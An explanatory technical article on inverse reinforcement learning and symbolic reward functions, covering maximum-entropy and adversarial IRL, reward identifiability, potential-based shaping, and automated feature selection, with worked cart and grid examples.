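# Learning Readable Symbolic Reward Functions from Expert Demonstrations

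## Inverse reinforcement learning and what makes a reward readable

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an expert is trying to achieve from recordings of the expert's behaviour, such as a taxi driver choosing roads or a simulated robot walking. An IRL method works out a reward function, which is a rule that scores every moment of the task and makes the expert's behaviour the best available, or close to it. Most recent methods represent this rule as a neural network, with thousands of numerical weights that nobody can read. A smaller group of methods returns a reward that a person can read: a short formula, a weighted list of features, a small automaton or a program.

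IRL borrows its vocabulary from ordinary reinforcement learning, where an engineer supplies the reward and the machine searches for the behaviour. Take a motorised cart on a straight track. At each time step the agent (the program that drives the cart) observes a *state*, here the cart's position and speed, and picks an *action*, here how much effort the motor puts in. The cart's new speed is half its old speed plus the effort. The agent then receives a reward:

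r = speed − 0.1 × effort²

The reward increases with speed and includes a penalty that rises steeply with effort. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. A crude example is "always push with effort 7". The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. This sum usually multiplies each reward by a *discount factor* once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less.

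With a discount factor of 0.9 and a three-step episode that starts from rest, always pushing with effort 7 gives speeds of 7, 10.5 and 12.25 and rewards of 2.1, 5.6 and 7.35. The return is 2.1 + 0.9 × 5.6 + 0.81 × 7.35, or about 13.09. Always pushing with effort 2 gives a return of 6.45. Effort 12 gives 6.19, because the squared penalty outweighs the extra speed. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

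Writing a reward by hand is harder than the cart example suggests. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a robot fitting a peg into a hole from camera images needs a non-trivial reward function. Roy (2024) warns in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a badly specified reward can produce unintended behaviour.

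In IRL, the learner is given a set of *demonstrations* instead of a reward. Each demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and usually actions. The learner can also simulate the environment or try things out in it. It must find a reward function r such that a policy with the highest return under r behaves like the expert. Given recordings of a cart that always pushes with effort 7, a good IRL method should produce something like the formula above, or one of the many other rewards that fit the same recordings.

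### Why not just copy the actions?

A simpler way to learn from an expert is behavioural cloning, which skips the reward and trains a policy to output the expert's action in each recorded state. Ho and Ermon (2016) explain in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that errors compound under this method. A small mistake takes the learner into a state slightly off the expert's path, where it has fewer examples to go by, so the next mistake is likely to be larger. IRL avoids this problem by ranking whole trajectories against one another. Cloning is still a reasonable method when data is plentiful. In Ho and Ermon's tests, it needed fewer demonstrations than their algorithm on a simple arm-reaching task, though on a simulated humanoid it never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance.

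The better argument for learning a reward is that it can still be useful after a change of circumstances that makes a copied policy fail. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tested this directly in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They had a simulated four-legged "ant" learn to run, then disabled and shrank two of its front legs. A policy that imitated the original expert failed to move the altered ant forward and scored −58.8. A new policy trained on a reward learned from the healthy ant turned the altered ant to face forwards, crawled on its hind legs and scored 130.3. This worked only when the reward was restricted to depend on the state alone. The success was also partial, since a policy trained on the ground-truth reward scored 315.5.

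### Scoring a reward by how probable it makes the expert

An IRL method needs a way to score candidate reward functions. Most methods use one of two scoring rules. Neither rule requires the reward to be a neural network, so methods for learning readable rewards can use them too.

The older rule comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the expert is noisy but prefers trajectories with a high return, exponentially so:

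P(trajectory) = exp(return) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(return) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Two trajectories with equal returns are equally probable. In the cart example, the effort-7 trajectory's return is 6.64 higher than the effort-2 trajectory's, so it is exp(6.64), or roughly 770, times as probable under the model. Many probability distributions over trajectories would match the expert's average behaviour. This one has the highest entropy, so it adds no preferences beyond those the match requires. It also tolerates blunders, because every possible trajectory has a nonzero probability.

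The best reward, on this rule, is the one that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of features, where a *feature* is any measurable quantity computed from the state or action, such as speed or effort². The logarithm of a demonstration's probability is then the weights times the demonstration's feature totals, minus log Z. Now differentiate with respect to the weights. The first part leaves the expert's feature totals. The derivative of log Z turns out to be the average feature totals over the trajectories that the model currently expects, in other words the learner's. So:

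gradient = expert's feature totals − learner's feature totals

In the cart example, suppose the current guess puts a weight of −0.35 on effort², and this penalty leads the learner to push with an effort of about 2. Its discounted total for effort² is 10.8, while the expert's is 132.8. (Strictly, the learner's total is an average over many possible trajectories, weighted by their probability.) Because the expert's total is larger, the weight rises from −0.35 towards zero, which reduces the penalty on effort, and the next learner pushes harder. Learning stops when the totals match. At that point the learner earns the same return as the expert, whatever the expert's real weights are, provided that the real reward is a weighted sum of those same features, which is a strong assumption.

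The formula for P(trajectory) is exact only when each action has one certain outcome. Gleave and Toyer illustrate how it fails otherwise with an agent that can take a long, safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half of the time and otherwise leads to a state worth −100. The simple model treats the agent as if it could avoid the bad outcome for a small fixed penalty, so it can conclude that the agent would take the shortcut. Maximum *causal* entropy IRL, a later version, fixes this by placing the randomness in the agent's choices and leaving the environment's probabilities unchanged. The gradient is still an expert term minus a learner term.

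### Scoring a reward with a discriminator

The learner's totals are expensive. To get them, the method has to solve a reinforcement learning problem under the current reward, nudge the reward, and solve the problem again. Adversarial methods avoid this by training the reward and the policy side by side. Between them sits a *discriminator*, a classifier that takes a state and an action and outputs D, the probability that the pair came from the expert and not from the learner. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method of Fu and colleagues, D has a fixed form:

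D = exp(r) / (exp(r) + policy probability)

The policy probability is the chance that the learner's current policy picks that action in that state. The algorithm can look this up, so r is the only unknown, and training the discriminator to distinguish expert pairs from learner pairs trains the reward. For example, if r is −1 for some pair, exp(r) is 0.37. If the learner would pick that action with probability 0.1, D is 0.79 and the pair counts as probably the expert's. At a probability of 0.37, D is one half.

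Training repeats three steps. The learner acts under its current policy, the algorithm adjusts r so that D separates the new data from the demonstrations, and then it improves the policy using log D − log(1 − D) as the reward. With the form of D above, that reward simplifies to r − log(policy probability). The second term is a bonus for unpredictability, so the policy is maximising reward plus entropy, as in the maximum-entropy model. Fu and colleagues prove that the discriminator's gradient matches the maximum-entropy gradient once the policy is optimal for the current r. The two rules therefore optimise the same objective, but the second takes much less computation on large problems.

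AIRL's better-known predecessor is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced. GAIL's discriminator is an ordinary classifier without AIRL's exp(r) term, and its labels are reversed, so D is high for the learner. When training succeeds, D settles at one half for every state and action, leaving no reward to extract. Sources therefore differ on whether GAIL counts as IRL. Ho and Ermon derived it as equivalent to running IRL and then reinforcement learning, and *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still presents it that way. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully classify it as an IRL method, because it does not recover the reward. The second view is more practical for anyone who wants a readable reward.

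Keeping the reward does little harm to imitation quality. With 50 demonstrations per task, Fu and colleagues' AIRL scored 1,238.6 on the unmodified ant, compared with GAIL's 1,358.7. On the half-cheetah, another simulated runner, AIRL scored 1,839.8 and GAIL scored 1,642.8.

### Why the reward became a neural network

Early IRL rewards were readable. Ziebart and colleagues applied their method to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 counts: miles on each type of road, miles at each speed and lane category, and the number of turns of each kind. The learned reward was a weight for each count, which the researchers converted into seconds. A reader could look up how many seconds a hard left turn or a mile of local road added, and each extra road segment added a fixed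 1.4 seconds. The model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

But somebody had to choose those 22 counts, and if drivers had been avoiding a bad neighbourhood, no setting of the weights could have expressed it. A weighted sum also cannot capture features that matter only in combination. For these reasons, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. The training signal is still the expert's visits to each state minus the learner's expected visits, and backpropagation, the standard procedure for training networks, passes that difference down to the weights. The linear reward is the special case of a network with a single layer. With wider layers, the network can work from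 raw map data, so nobody has to design spatial features by hand.

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with two methods restricted to weighted sums of features. On small classic tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, the restricted methods mostly came near expert performance. On the simulated ant, they did worse than choosing actions at random, while GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance across the physics-based tasks. A short reward has the best chance on tasks like the cart and pole.

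With neural network rewards, people could no longer look up what each number meant. Ho and Ermon's networks had two hidden layers of 100 units each. A reward network of that size with only two inputs, speed and effort, has 10,501 adjustable numbers. An optimiser set all of them, and no designer assigned any of them a meaning. A person can compute the network's score for any state, but knowing the scores for a thousand states doesn't guarantee what the next one will be.

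### What counts as a symbolic reward

A *symbolic reward* is a reward written in explicit symbols that a person can read. One form is a weighted list of features, like the taxi reward. People choose the features beforehand, and the method learns the weights. A formula is more flexible because it can combine quantities in ways that a weighted list cannot, such as speed / (1 + effort), but the method must then discover the structure as well as the constants. A decision tree splits the states by yes-or-no tests and gives each group its own reward.

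Some rewards depend on earlier events as well as the present state. Suppose the cart earns 10 points for reaching the depot only if it picked up a parcel on the way. Its position and speed at the depot are the same either way, so no formula over those two quantities can express the rule. An automaton can express it with a few named stages ("no parcel yet", "parcel on board", "delivered"), connected by arrows that represent the events that move the task along and carry the rewards. A program is the most general form, with conditions, loops and helper functions. It might score the distance to the charger when the battery is low and use the speed formula the rest of the time.

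In one of the founding papers of IRL, Ng and Russell added a penalty on the size of the rewards, which favoured simple rewards that are non-zero in only a few states (The Gradient, *Learning from humans*). Finding a whole formula is a bigger task, usually called *symbolic regression*. It involves searching over both the structure and the constants of the formula, normally with a loss that trades accuracy against simplicity. Mower, Zong and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics*, used it to predict the torques in a robot arm's joints. On data from a real seven-joint arm, their formulas generalised substantially better than neural networks, which tended to overfit. This is encouraging for readable models, but they had a torque value for every data point. IRL data contains the expert's behaviour but not the expert's reward, so a method has to judge a candidate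 formula indirectly, for example by one of the two scoring rules above.

Search methods usually store a formula as an *expression tree*, with operators at the branches and variables or constants at the leaves. The cart's reward looks like this:

```
        −
       / \
   speed  ×
         / \
      0.1   ^
           / \
      effort  2
```

It has seven nodes: three operators (minus, times, power) and four leaves (speed, 0.1, effort, 2). With a "square" operator it would have six, so node counts are comparable only between methods that use the same operators.

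Node count is a convenient way to measure complexity, but it doesn't reliably show how readable a formula is. The reward r = speed × exp(−(effort × speed)) also has seven nodes, but the effect of speed depends on effort, and working out how takes a little calculus or a plot. At an effort of 0.5, the reward rises with speed up to a speed of 2 and then falls. At an effort of 2, it peaks at a speed of 0.5. A nested formula of 30 nodes can contain several such interactions, each inside the next, with the same variable appearing in four or five places. Such a formula is symbolic by definition because every symbol in it is explicit, and a patient person could compute its value for any state by hand, but hardly anyone could tell what behavior it rewards by looking at it.

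A weighted sum of the same size is easy to read because each term makes sense without the others. This is true of a sum with eight features and eight weights, which makes a tree of 31 nodes, and of the taxi reward, whose 22 features would make a tree of 87. Names matter too, since a formula over "forward speed" is more useful to a reader than the same formula over "input 17".

### What a readable reward is supposed to be good for

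People who favour symbolic rewards claim that these rewards let a person predict what the agent will do, verify that the reward is the right one, and correct it when it is not. These are empirical claims, and each could be false, even though they sound almost true by definition.

A reward describes an agent's goal, but predicting the agent's behaviour also requires knowing how its environment works. The cart's formula is about as readable as a reward gets, yet the number 7 doesn't appear in it. To find that 7 beats 2 and 12, a reader also needs the discount factor, the length of the episode and the rule that speed halves at every step. For a legged robot, working out the effects of the environment is far beyond mental arithmetic. User studies would be needed to test whether readers predict behaviour better with a formula than with, say, a video of the agent.

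Verification looks more promising. A reader can see that the cart's reward has no term for collisions or for the end of the track, whereas finding a missing term in a network would require luck in choosing test states. But a readable reward can still be wrong. If the cart measures speed at its wheels, then wheels spinning in place count as speed, and the word "speed" in the formula doesn't reveal this. The formula may also fit the expert's behavior throughout the demonstrations but differ from the expert's real aim in states the expert never visited.

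A symbolic reward differs most from a network in how it is corrected. To make the cart gentler, an engineer changes a coefficient from 0.1 to 0.3 and retrains the policy, and the best steady effort drops from about 7 to about 2.3. A network has no single number to adjust this way, so the usual remedy is to collect more demonstrations and train it again. But changing a coefficient can have side effects. In the taxi reward, the penalty per mile of local road overlaps with the fixed penalty per road segment, since local routes tend to consist of many short segments. Raising either penalty to keep taxis off back streets may change other routes too, in ways that aren't obvious from the list of weights.

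## Why the same demonstrations fit many different rewards

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that infinitely many rewards may fit the same policy in a fixed environment. More data doesn't resolve this, because rewards that lead to the same behaviour produce the same demonstrations. Researchers call such a reward *partially identifiable* because the demonstrations only narrow it down to a class of equivalent rewards. The IRL method returns one member of that class, and when the reward is symbolic, this choice determines which formula the reader sees.

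The simplest equivalent rewards differ only in scale. Doubling the cart's reward gives 2 × speed − 0.2 × effort², which doubles every return, so effort 7 still beats efforts 2 and 12. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to the reward are undetectable for many types of data. If the expert always acts optimally, the demonstrations leave the scale and much else undetermined, since any change that keeps the best actions best fits them equally well. Demonstrations from a noisy expert reveal more, because the scale affects how often the expert makes mistakes. Under the maximum-entropy model, doubling the cart's reward makes effort 7 nearly 600,000 times as probable as effort 2, up from roughly 770. The frequency of mistakes therefore reveals the scale, but only if the expert's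 noise level is already known.

Adding a constant to every reward also doesn't change which behavior is optimal in a task that never ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, an extra 1 per step adds 10 to every return. If the agent can end the task, however, the same constant gives it an incentive to take longer.

### The shaping theorem

A subtler change can alter almost every number in a reward and still leave the best behaviour alone. Give each state a number of your choice, its *potential*, with 0 for any state that ends the episode. Then replace the reward r with

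new r = r + discount × potential of next state − potential of current state

This is potential-based shaping. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that the new reward has the same optimal policies as the old one, for any choice of potentials and any environment.

The proof amounts to adding up the extra terms along a trajectory. The first step adds the discounted potential of the second state. The second step subtracts the potential of that same state, and because this happens one step later, the discount applies to it too. The two terms cancel, and so do all the later pairs. What remains is the potential of the starting state (the last potential is 0 if the episode ends, and discounting shrinks it to nothing if it doesn't):

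new return = old return − potential of starting state

The agent can't choose where it starts, so every policy loses the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. Klassen (2016) points out in lecture slides that this is true of bad policies as well as good ones, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which every state has the same potential. The constant can change the ranking when an episode can end, because the final state's potential has to be 0.

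The maximum-entropy score can't detect shaping either. In a deterministic environment, lowering the return of every trajectory from a given start by the same amount multiplies exp(return) and Z by the same factor, which cancels, so the demonstrations are equally probable under an unshaped reward and a heavily shaped one.

The theorem also has a converse. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, unless one assumes more about the environment, after any change other than shaping and positive scaling, the best policy under the new reward can be a bad one under the original. Klassen gives the example of a bicycle that receives a reward of −1 per step and 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forwards now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the bicycle can gain 1 from every forwards-and-back loop, forever, and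 has no reason to reach the goal. Klassen also quotes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle with a similar bonus rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Shaping with a potential fixes the problem by also subtracting 3 for each step back.

### A correct reward that misleads its reader

Consider an environment with three states, A, B and a goal G. From A the agent can move to B. From B it can move to G, return to A or stay where it is. Entering G pays 1 and ends the episode, nothing else pays anything, and the discount factor is 0.9. Now shape this reward with potentials of 0 for A, 5 for B and 0 for G:

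| Move | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| B to G | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −4 |
| B to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −5 |
| Stay at B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 | −0.5 |

Anyone who reads the last column will conclude that the expert likes reaching B and would pay to avoid the goal. But the best policy still goes straight to G, as the returns from B show:

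| Plan, starting from B | Original return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| Go to G | 1 | −4 |
| Stay once, then go to G | 0.9 | −0.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = −4.1 |
| Visit A, come back, go to G | 0.81 | −5 + 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.81 × (−4) = −4.19 |
| Stay at B forever | 0 | −0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = −5 |

Every shaped return from B is 5 lower than the original because B's potential is 5. From A, the trip to the goal returns 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 under the shaped reward, the same as under the original, because A's potential is 0. Moving back and forth between A and B to collect the 4.5 repeatedly gains nothing, because each move back to A has a reward of −5, and 4.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0.

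This is a serious problem for readable rewards. The shaped reward is correct by the standard of IRL and has only four numbers, each clearly labeled, yet a person could read it carefully and get the expert's goal backwards. Reading a reward one term at a time is safe only if the reader knows it contains no shaping, and the demonstrations don't guarantee that.

### Rewriting a reward before reading it

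By the shaping theorem, every choice of potentials gives an equivalent reward, so a program can search for the potentials that make the reward easiest to read. Jenner and Gleave (2022) built such a program in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*. It only needs to evaluate the learned reward, so it works on a neural network as well as on a formula. It adjusts the potentials by gradient descent to minimise one of two objectives. The sparse objective measures the average size of the reward. Minimising it pushes most rewards towards zero, so the reader has only a few moves to look at. The smooth objective measures how much the reward changes from one step to the next, and minimising it favours rewards that a reader can follow as a trend.

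On a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 1 at a corner square, Jenner and Gleave disguised the reward with several potentials, including random ones. Their program recovered a reward close to the original each time. It also recovered a denser reward that favoured a diagonal path to the goal.

Rewards learned from data were harder to simplify. On the same grids, the rewards that AIRL learned from simulated demonstrations differed so much from the ground-truth reward that no potential could account for the difference. Rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of trajectories also stayed noisy, although the goal square tended to stand out a little more. Results were better on mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to get out of a valley. The program made comparison-based rewards much simpler there but didn't remove all the noise. Because it could strip hand-made shaping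 from the ground-truth reward on this task, Jenner and Gleave conclude that the leftover noise is probably real error in the learned reward. That would make the rewriting useful for diagnosing errors even when the rewritten reward is still hard to read. However, they judged whether the rewritten rewards were easier to understand by inspecting plots themselves, and they ran no user study.

The choice of cost matters as well. In the three-state example, the sizes of the four shaped rewards add up to 14 and those of the original rewards to 1. With potentials of 0.9 for A and 1 for B, the total falls to 0.29, because both moves towards the goal give 0, going back to A gives −0.19 and staying at B gives −0.1. So the sparse cost ranks small penalties for delay above the original reward, even though they no longer show where the goal is. This version is no more wrong than the others, and some readers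 may prefer it, but it isn't what the designer wrote.

Jenner and Gleave also warn that shaping can make a policy easier or harder to learn. Designers use shaping to make learning easier, and some robotics methods learn a potential for the same reason. An agent trained on the rewritten reward may therefore behave differently from one trained on the original, even though the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

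### States that the expert never visits

Shaping preserves the best behaviour everywhere, but demonstrations usually cover only part of the environment. Suppose that B also leads to a state C, from which the agent can only go to G. An optimal expert goes directly from B to G and never enters C. The reward for moving from C to G could then be 50, as long as the reward for entering C is below −44, since anything higher would make the detour worthwhile. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that rewards in unvisited states can vary freely, provided that the rewards for entering those states are low enough to offset any rewards that follow. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing about the expert from the learned reward for C.

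A noisy expert tries every action sooner or later, so unlimited recordings would reveal the policy in every state that the expert can reach. Real sets of demonstrations are much smaller, and they rarely include states that the expert tends to avoid. For example, fifty recordings of competent driving will rarely show the car in a ditch.

Random outcomes also let different rewards fit the same demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer's shortcut has an even chance of reaching the goal, for a reward of 1, or ending in disaster, for a reward of −100, so its average reward is −49.5. Swapping the two rewards leaves the average unchanged, so the expert would behave identically. But if somebody repairs the shortcut so that it always reaches the goal, taking it gives 1 under the true reward and −100 under the swapped one. Skalse and colleagues show that this can happen wherever the environment's probabilities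 change, and that the learned reward can then take essentially any value. Their result depends on letting the reward refer to the state in which a move ends, so a method that searches only for formulas over the current state and action avoids this particular problem.

### Extra information that narrows the choice

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculated exactly how much the reward can still vary when the learner knows the environment, the discount factor, the expert's noise level and the expert's complete policy. The learner can choose any number for each state as the expected return from that state onwards (including the bonus for unpredictability). For each set of choices, exactly one reward over states and actions produces both those numbers and the expert's policy.

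Many reward functions fit the same policy because the policy gives fewer equations than there are reward values to find. A grid of 100 squares with five actions each has 500 reward values. The policy gives five probabilities per square, but they must add up to 1, so only four are independent. This leaves 400 equations for 500 unknowns, so one number per square is free, and it plays the same role as a potential.

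Observing an expert with a second discount factor can remove this freedom. If the discount factor in the three-state example drops from 0.9 to 0.85, going from B to G under the shaped reward still returns −4, but staying at B forever now returns −0.5 / 0.15, or about −3.3, so the best policy is to stay. Under the original reward, the best policy is still to go to G. An expert with this lower discount factor who goes to G therefore rules out the shaped reward. For the same reason, an agent retrained on a learned reward with a different discount factor may not behave the same way. Cao and colleagues prove that observing two experts with the same reward but different discount factors, or in different environments, identifies the reward up to a constant if the two settings differ enough. If they barely differ, small errors in estimating the policies can cause large errors in the reward.

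For a perfectly rational expert, Cao and colleagues cite the earlier paper *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which shows that suitably chosen environments identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to its scale and a constant. Both results rely on restricting the form of the reward. If the reward can also depend on the next state, the shaping theorem applies in every environment with the same discount factor, so adding more of these environments cannot reveal the shaping.

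Restricting the reward to depend only on states can be enough to identify it, even from a single environment. This restriction let Fu and colleagues' learned reward work on the altered ant. Cao and colleagues found that Fu's theoretical conditions were imprecise and replaced them. In an environment without chance, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all the states are *linked*. Two states are linked if a single state can lead to either of them, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. The three-state example meets this condition because B can lead to A, B or G.

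A delivery cart that strictly alternates between loading and driving fails the test. Adding 9 to the reward in every loading state and subtracting 10 in every driving state doesn't change its behaviour, because with a discount factor of 0.9, each load and the drive after it contribute 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. A reader of the new reward would think the expert likes loading and dislikes driving.

The true reward also has to satisfy this restriction. The cart's reward in the first section penalizes effort, which is an action, so no reward over states alone can be correct. The assumption can be partly tested. Cao and colleagues derive equations that have a solution only if some state-only reward explains the observed policy, and there are usually many more equations than unknowns.

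A known deadline can help in a similar way. An expert with three steps left may act differently from one with thirty, and the difference lets the learner separate immediate rewards from future ones. Cao and colleagues show that a known deadline also identifies the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time, the learner knows what the final state is worth, and the available actions are varied enough.

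All of these results assume an expert who discounts rewards by the same factor at every step. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies experts who discount in other ways.

### Is the shortest formula the right one?

One way to choose among so many candidates is to take the shortest formula that fits. This is safe when the rewards differ only by shaping, because they all lead to the same optimal policies and the shortest is usually easier to read, but it is riskier when the rewards merely agree on the demonstrations.

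The cart shows how the rule can fail. Its true reward has seven nodes. The formula −|effort − 7| has only five and fits an expert who always pushes with effort 7, but it describes the expert's habit without the reason for it. On a smoother track, where the cart keeps all of its speed between steps, the best steady effort is about 9.6 under the true reward but still 7 under the shorter formula. Skalse and colleagues remark that when two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in biases. A preference for short formulas is one such bias.

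Recordings from both tracks would expose the short formula, assuming the expert is competent. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They split an expert into a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the expert's biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the behaviour, so any reward can fit it, given a suitable planner, and observing the expert in more environments may not help.

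Armstrong and Mindermann then ask whether preferring simple explanations would let the learner identify the right reward. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Running the planner on the reward produces the expert's policy, so this program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. But adding a few instructions to a program for the policy is enough to produce an absurd explanation. One is that the expert wants nothing and follows the policy regardless. Another is that the expert receives 1 for every action the policy prescribes and greedily collects it, which is close to the cart's −|effort − 7|. These explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation can be.

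Preferring simpler explanations doesn't even determine the sign of the reward. The cart's driver could want to go fast and save effort, and choose the best actions for that goal. The driver would behave the same way if they wanted to go slowly and waste effort, but always chose the worst actions for that goal. The second explanation adds only two minus signs, one in the reward and one in the planner.

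The argument has two weak points. First, program length depends on the programming language, and one can always invent a language that makes the sensible explanation the shortest, so the proofs assume a language that expresses a few basic operations briefly. Second, Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify the expert's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the explanation would need to include the size of each effect.

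IRL methods avoid the problem by fixing the planner in advance. The maximum-entropy model assumes that the expert mostly prefers higher returns, which rules out the driver who does everything backwards. This assumption is reasonable for a simulated expert trained by reinforcement learning on a known reward, but doubtful for people. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it practically impossible for a simple model to fully capture the relationship between human preferences and behaviour. Random slips do limited damage because the model allows for them, but a systematic mistake becomes part of the learned reward. If Pittsburgh's taxi drivers habitually overestimated how long a hard left turn takes, the learned penalty for left turns would combine their misjudgement with any real dislike of turning left, and we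 couldn't separate the two from the GPS traces alone.

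## Selecting a short weighted list of features

The simplest symbolic reward is a weighted sum of features. It can still express complicated preferences because a feature can be any function of the state. For example, the cart's effort² term is nonlinear, but its weight of −0.1 is a single number that maximum-entropy IRL can learn.

Choosing the features is the hard part. A short list may leave out something the expert cares about. For example, the taxi features of Ziebart and colleagues left out bad neighbourhoods. A long list is harder to read and gives the learning algorithm more accidental patterns to fit.

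### Building features from yes-or-no tests

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) proposed an early solution in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A person supplies a large set of simple yes-or-no tests, such as whether a car is in the middle lane, and the algorithm combines them into features. It first assigns each state a reward so that the rewards together explain the expert's actions. It then fits a regression tree to those rewards, which splits the states by one test at a time. The test results along each branch form a combination, such as "speed 4 and a police car nearby", which becomes a feature when the algorithm repeats these two steps.

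Levine and colleagues tested their method on a simulated highway, where one expert avoided speeding in the right-hand lane. The learned policy drove at an average speed of 2.31, close to the expert's 2.41. Maximum margin planning, an older method that only puts weights on the supplied tests, averaged 1.07. They attribute this gap to the many irrelevant tests, which overwhelm the older method because it can't discard them. A variant of the older method, which started from a relevant speed test and added combinations later, matched the expert's average speed exactly but sometimes sped in the right-hand lane.

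*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) also combines yes-or-no tests, but starts from a probability distribution that favours short lists. One experiment used a grid scattered with coloured objects. The true reward was 1 near both a colour-1 object and a colour-2 object, −2 near colour 1 but not colour 2, and 0 elsewhere. Choi and Kim's method produced four features, while Levine and colleagues' method produced 21. Two of the four were exactly the right conditions, with weights of 8.61 and −11.53. The other two mentioned a third colour, which has no effect on the true reward. One of these had a weight of −7.29, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the expert cares about the third colour.

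Choi and Kim also learned a nine-feature reward from 500 taxi trips in San Francisco. It predicted 48.4% of the distance driven, compared with 42.8% for maximum-entropy IRL with the uncombined tests. The largest penalty, −2.40, is for a hard left turn. The next feature has more conditions: on a highway, not on a secondary street, not below 20 mph, and neither turning softly right nor going straight. The second condition is redundant because no road in the data is both a highway and a secondary street. The other conditions together roughly mean "turning on a highway, except onto an exit ramp".

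Both methods still need a person to supply the right tests. This is manageable for lanes and turns, but much harder for a legged robot whose state is a list of 17 positions and velocities.

### Generating and ranking the candidates automatically

*Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024) generates candidate features from the state variables. The candidates are each variable on its own and every product of two or three variables, including squares and cubes. With 17 variables, this gives 1,139 candidates.

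These products correspond to statistical moments. If the learner matches the expert's average for a variable and for its square, it also matches the variance, and third-order products extend this to skewness (how lopsided the distribution is). A cart that alternates between speeds of 0 and 2 has the same average speed as one with a constant speed of 1. But its average squared speed is 2 instead of 1, so a reward with a speed² feature can distinguish the two. The earlier paper *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) proved the result for means and variances, using products of at most two variables.

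Choosing among the candidate features requires a measure of how good each demonstration is, but the data contains no rewards. The maximum-entropy model assumes that trajectories with higher returns are more probable, so the method estimates each demonstration's probability and uses the logarithm as a stand-in label for its return.

The estimate comes from *kernel density estimation*, which places a small bump of probability on every recorded state and adds the bumps. States in crowded regions therefore get high values. Applying the same method to pairs of consecutive states gives the probability of each step, and the log-probabilities of the steps are summed to label the whole trajectory.

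Next, the method totals each candidate feature over each trajectory and uses the F-statistic to measure how well the totals predict the labels. The F-statistic rises with the strength of the correlation, whether positive or negative. With 150 trajectories, a correlation of 0.5 gives an F-statistic of about 49, and a correlation of 0.1 gives about 1.5. The method keeps the top 10 to 20 candidates, depending on the task. This step doesn't train any policies, so checking thousands of candidates takes little compute.

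The ranking also uses trajectories from a poorly trained agent, which had only 40,000 simulation steps of training. Each of these trajectories gets a random label from the range covered by the lowest tenth of the expert's labels.

Finally, maximum-entropy IRL learns the weights over 50 rounds by comparing the expert's feature totals with the learner's. In each round, soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a policy on the current reward. The finished reward can then be used to train a new policy from scratch.

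### Do frequent trajectories earn high rewards?

The stand-in labels rest on the assumption that experts want what they do often. The simulated experts fit this assumption well because they were also trained with soft actor-critic, which maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability. Recordings of people may not fit it. A taxi route can be common because many passengers are going to the airport, but under this assumption its popularity would count as evidence that drivers like it.

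Competent demonstrations also tend to resemble one another, which leaves little variation to learn from. Suppose the cart's demonstrations are three runs with steady efforts of 6, 7 and 8 and returns of 12.85, 13.09 and 12.80. Even if the labels matched these returns perfectly, their correlation with total speed would be only −0.17, which also has the wrong sign. Their correlation with effort² would be −0.21. Together the two features determine the return exactly, but their effects almost cancel near the best effort, so a ranking that considers one feature at a time could drop both.

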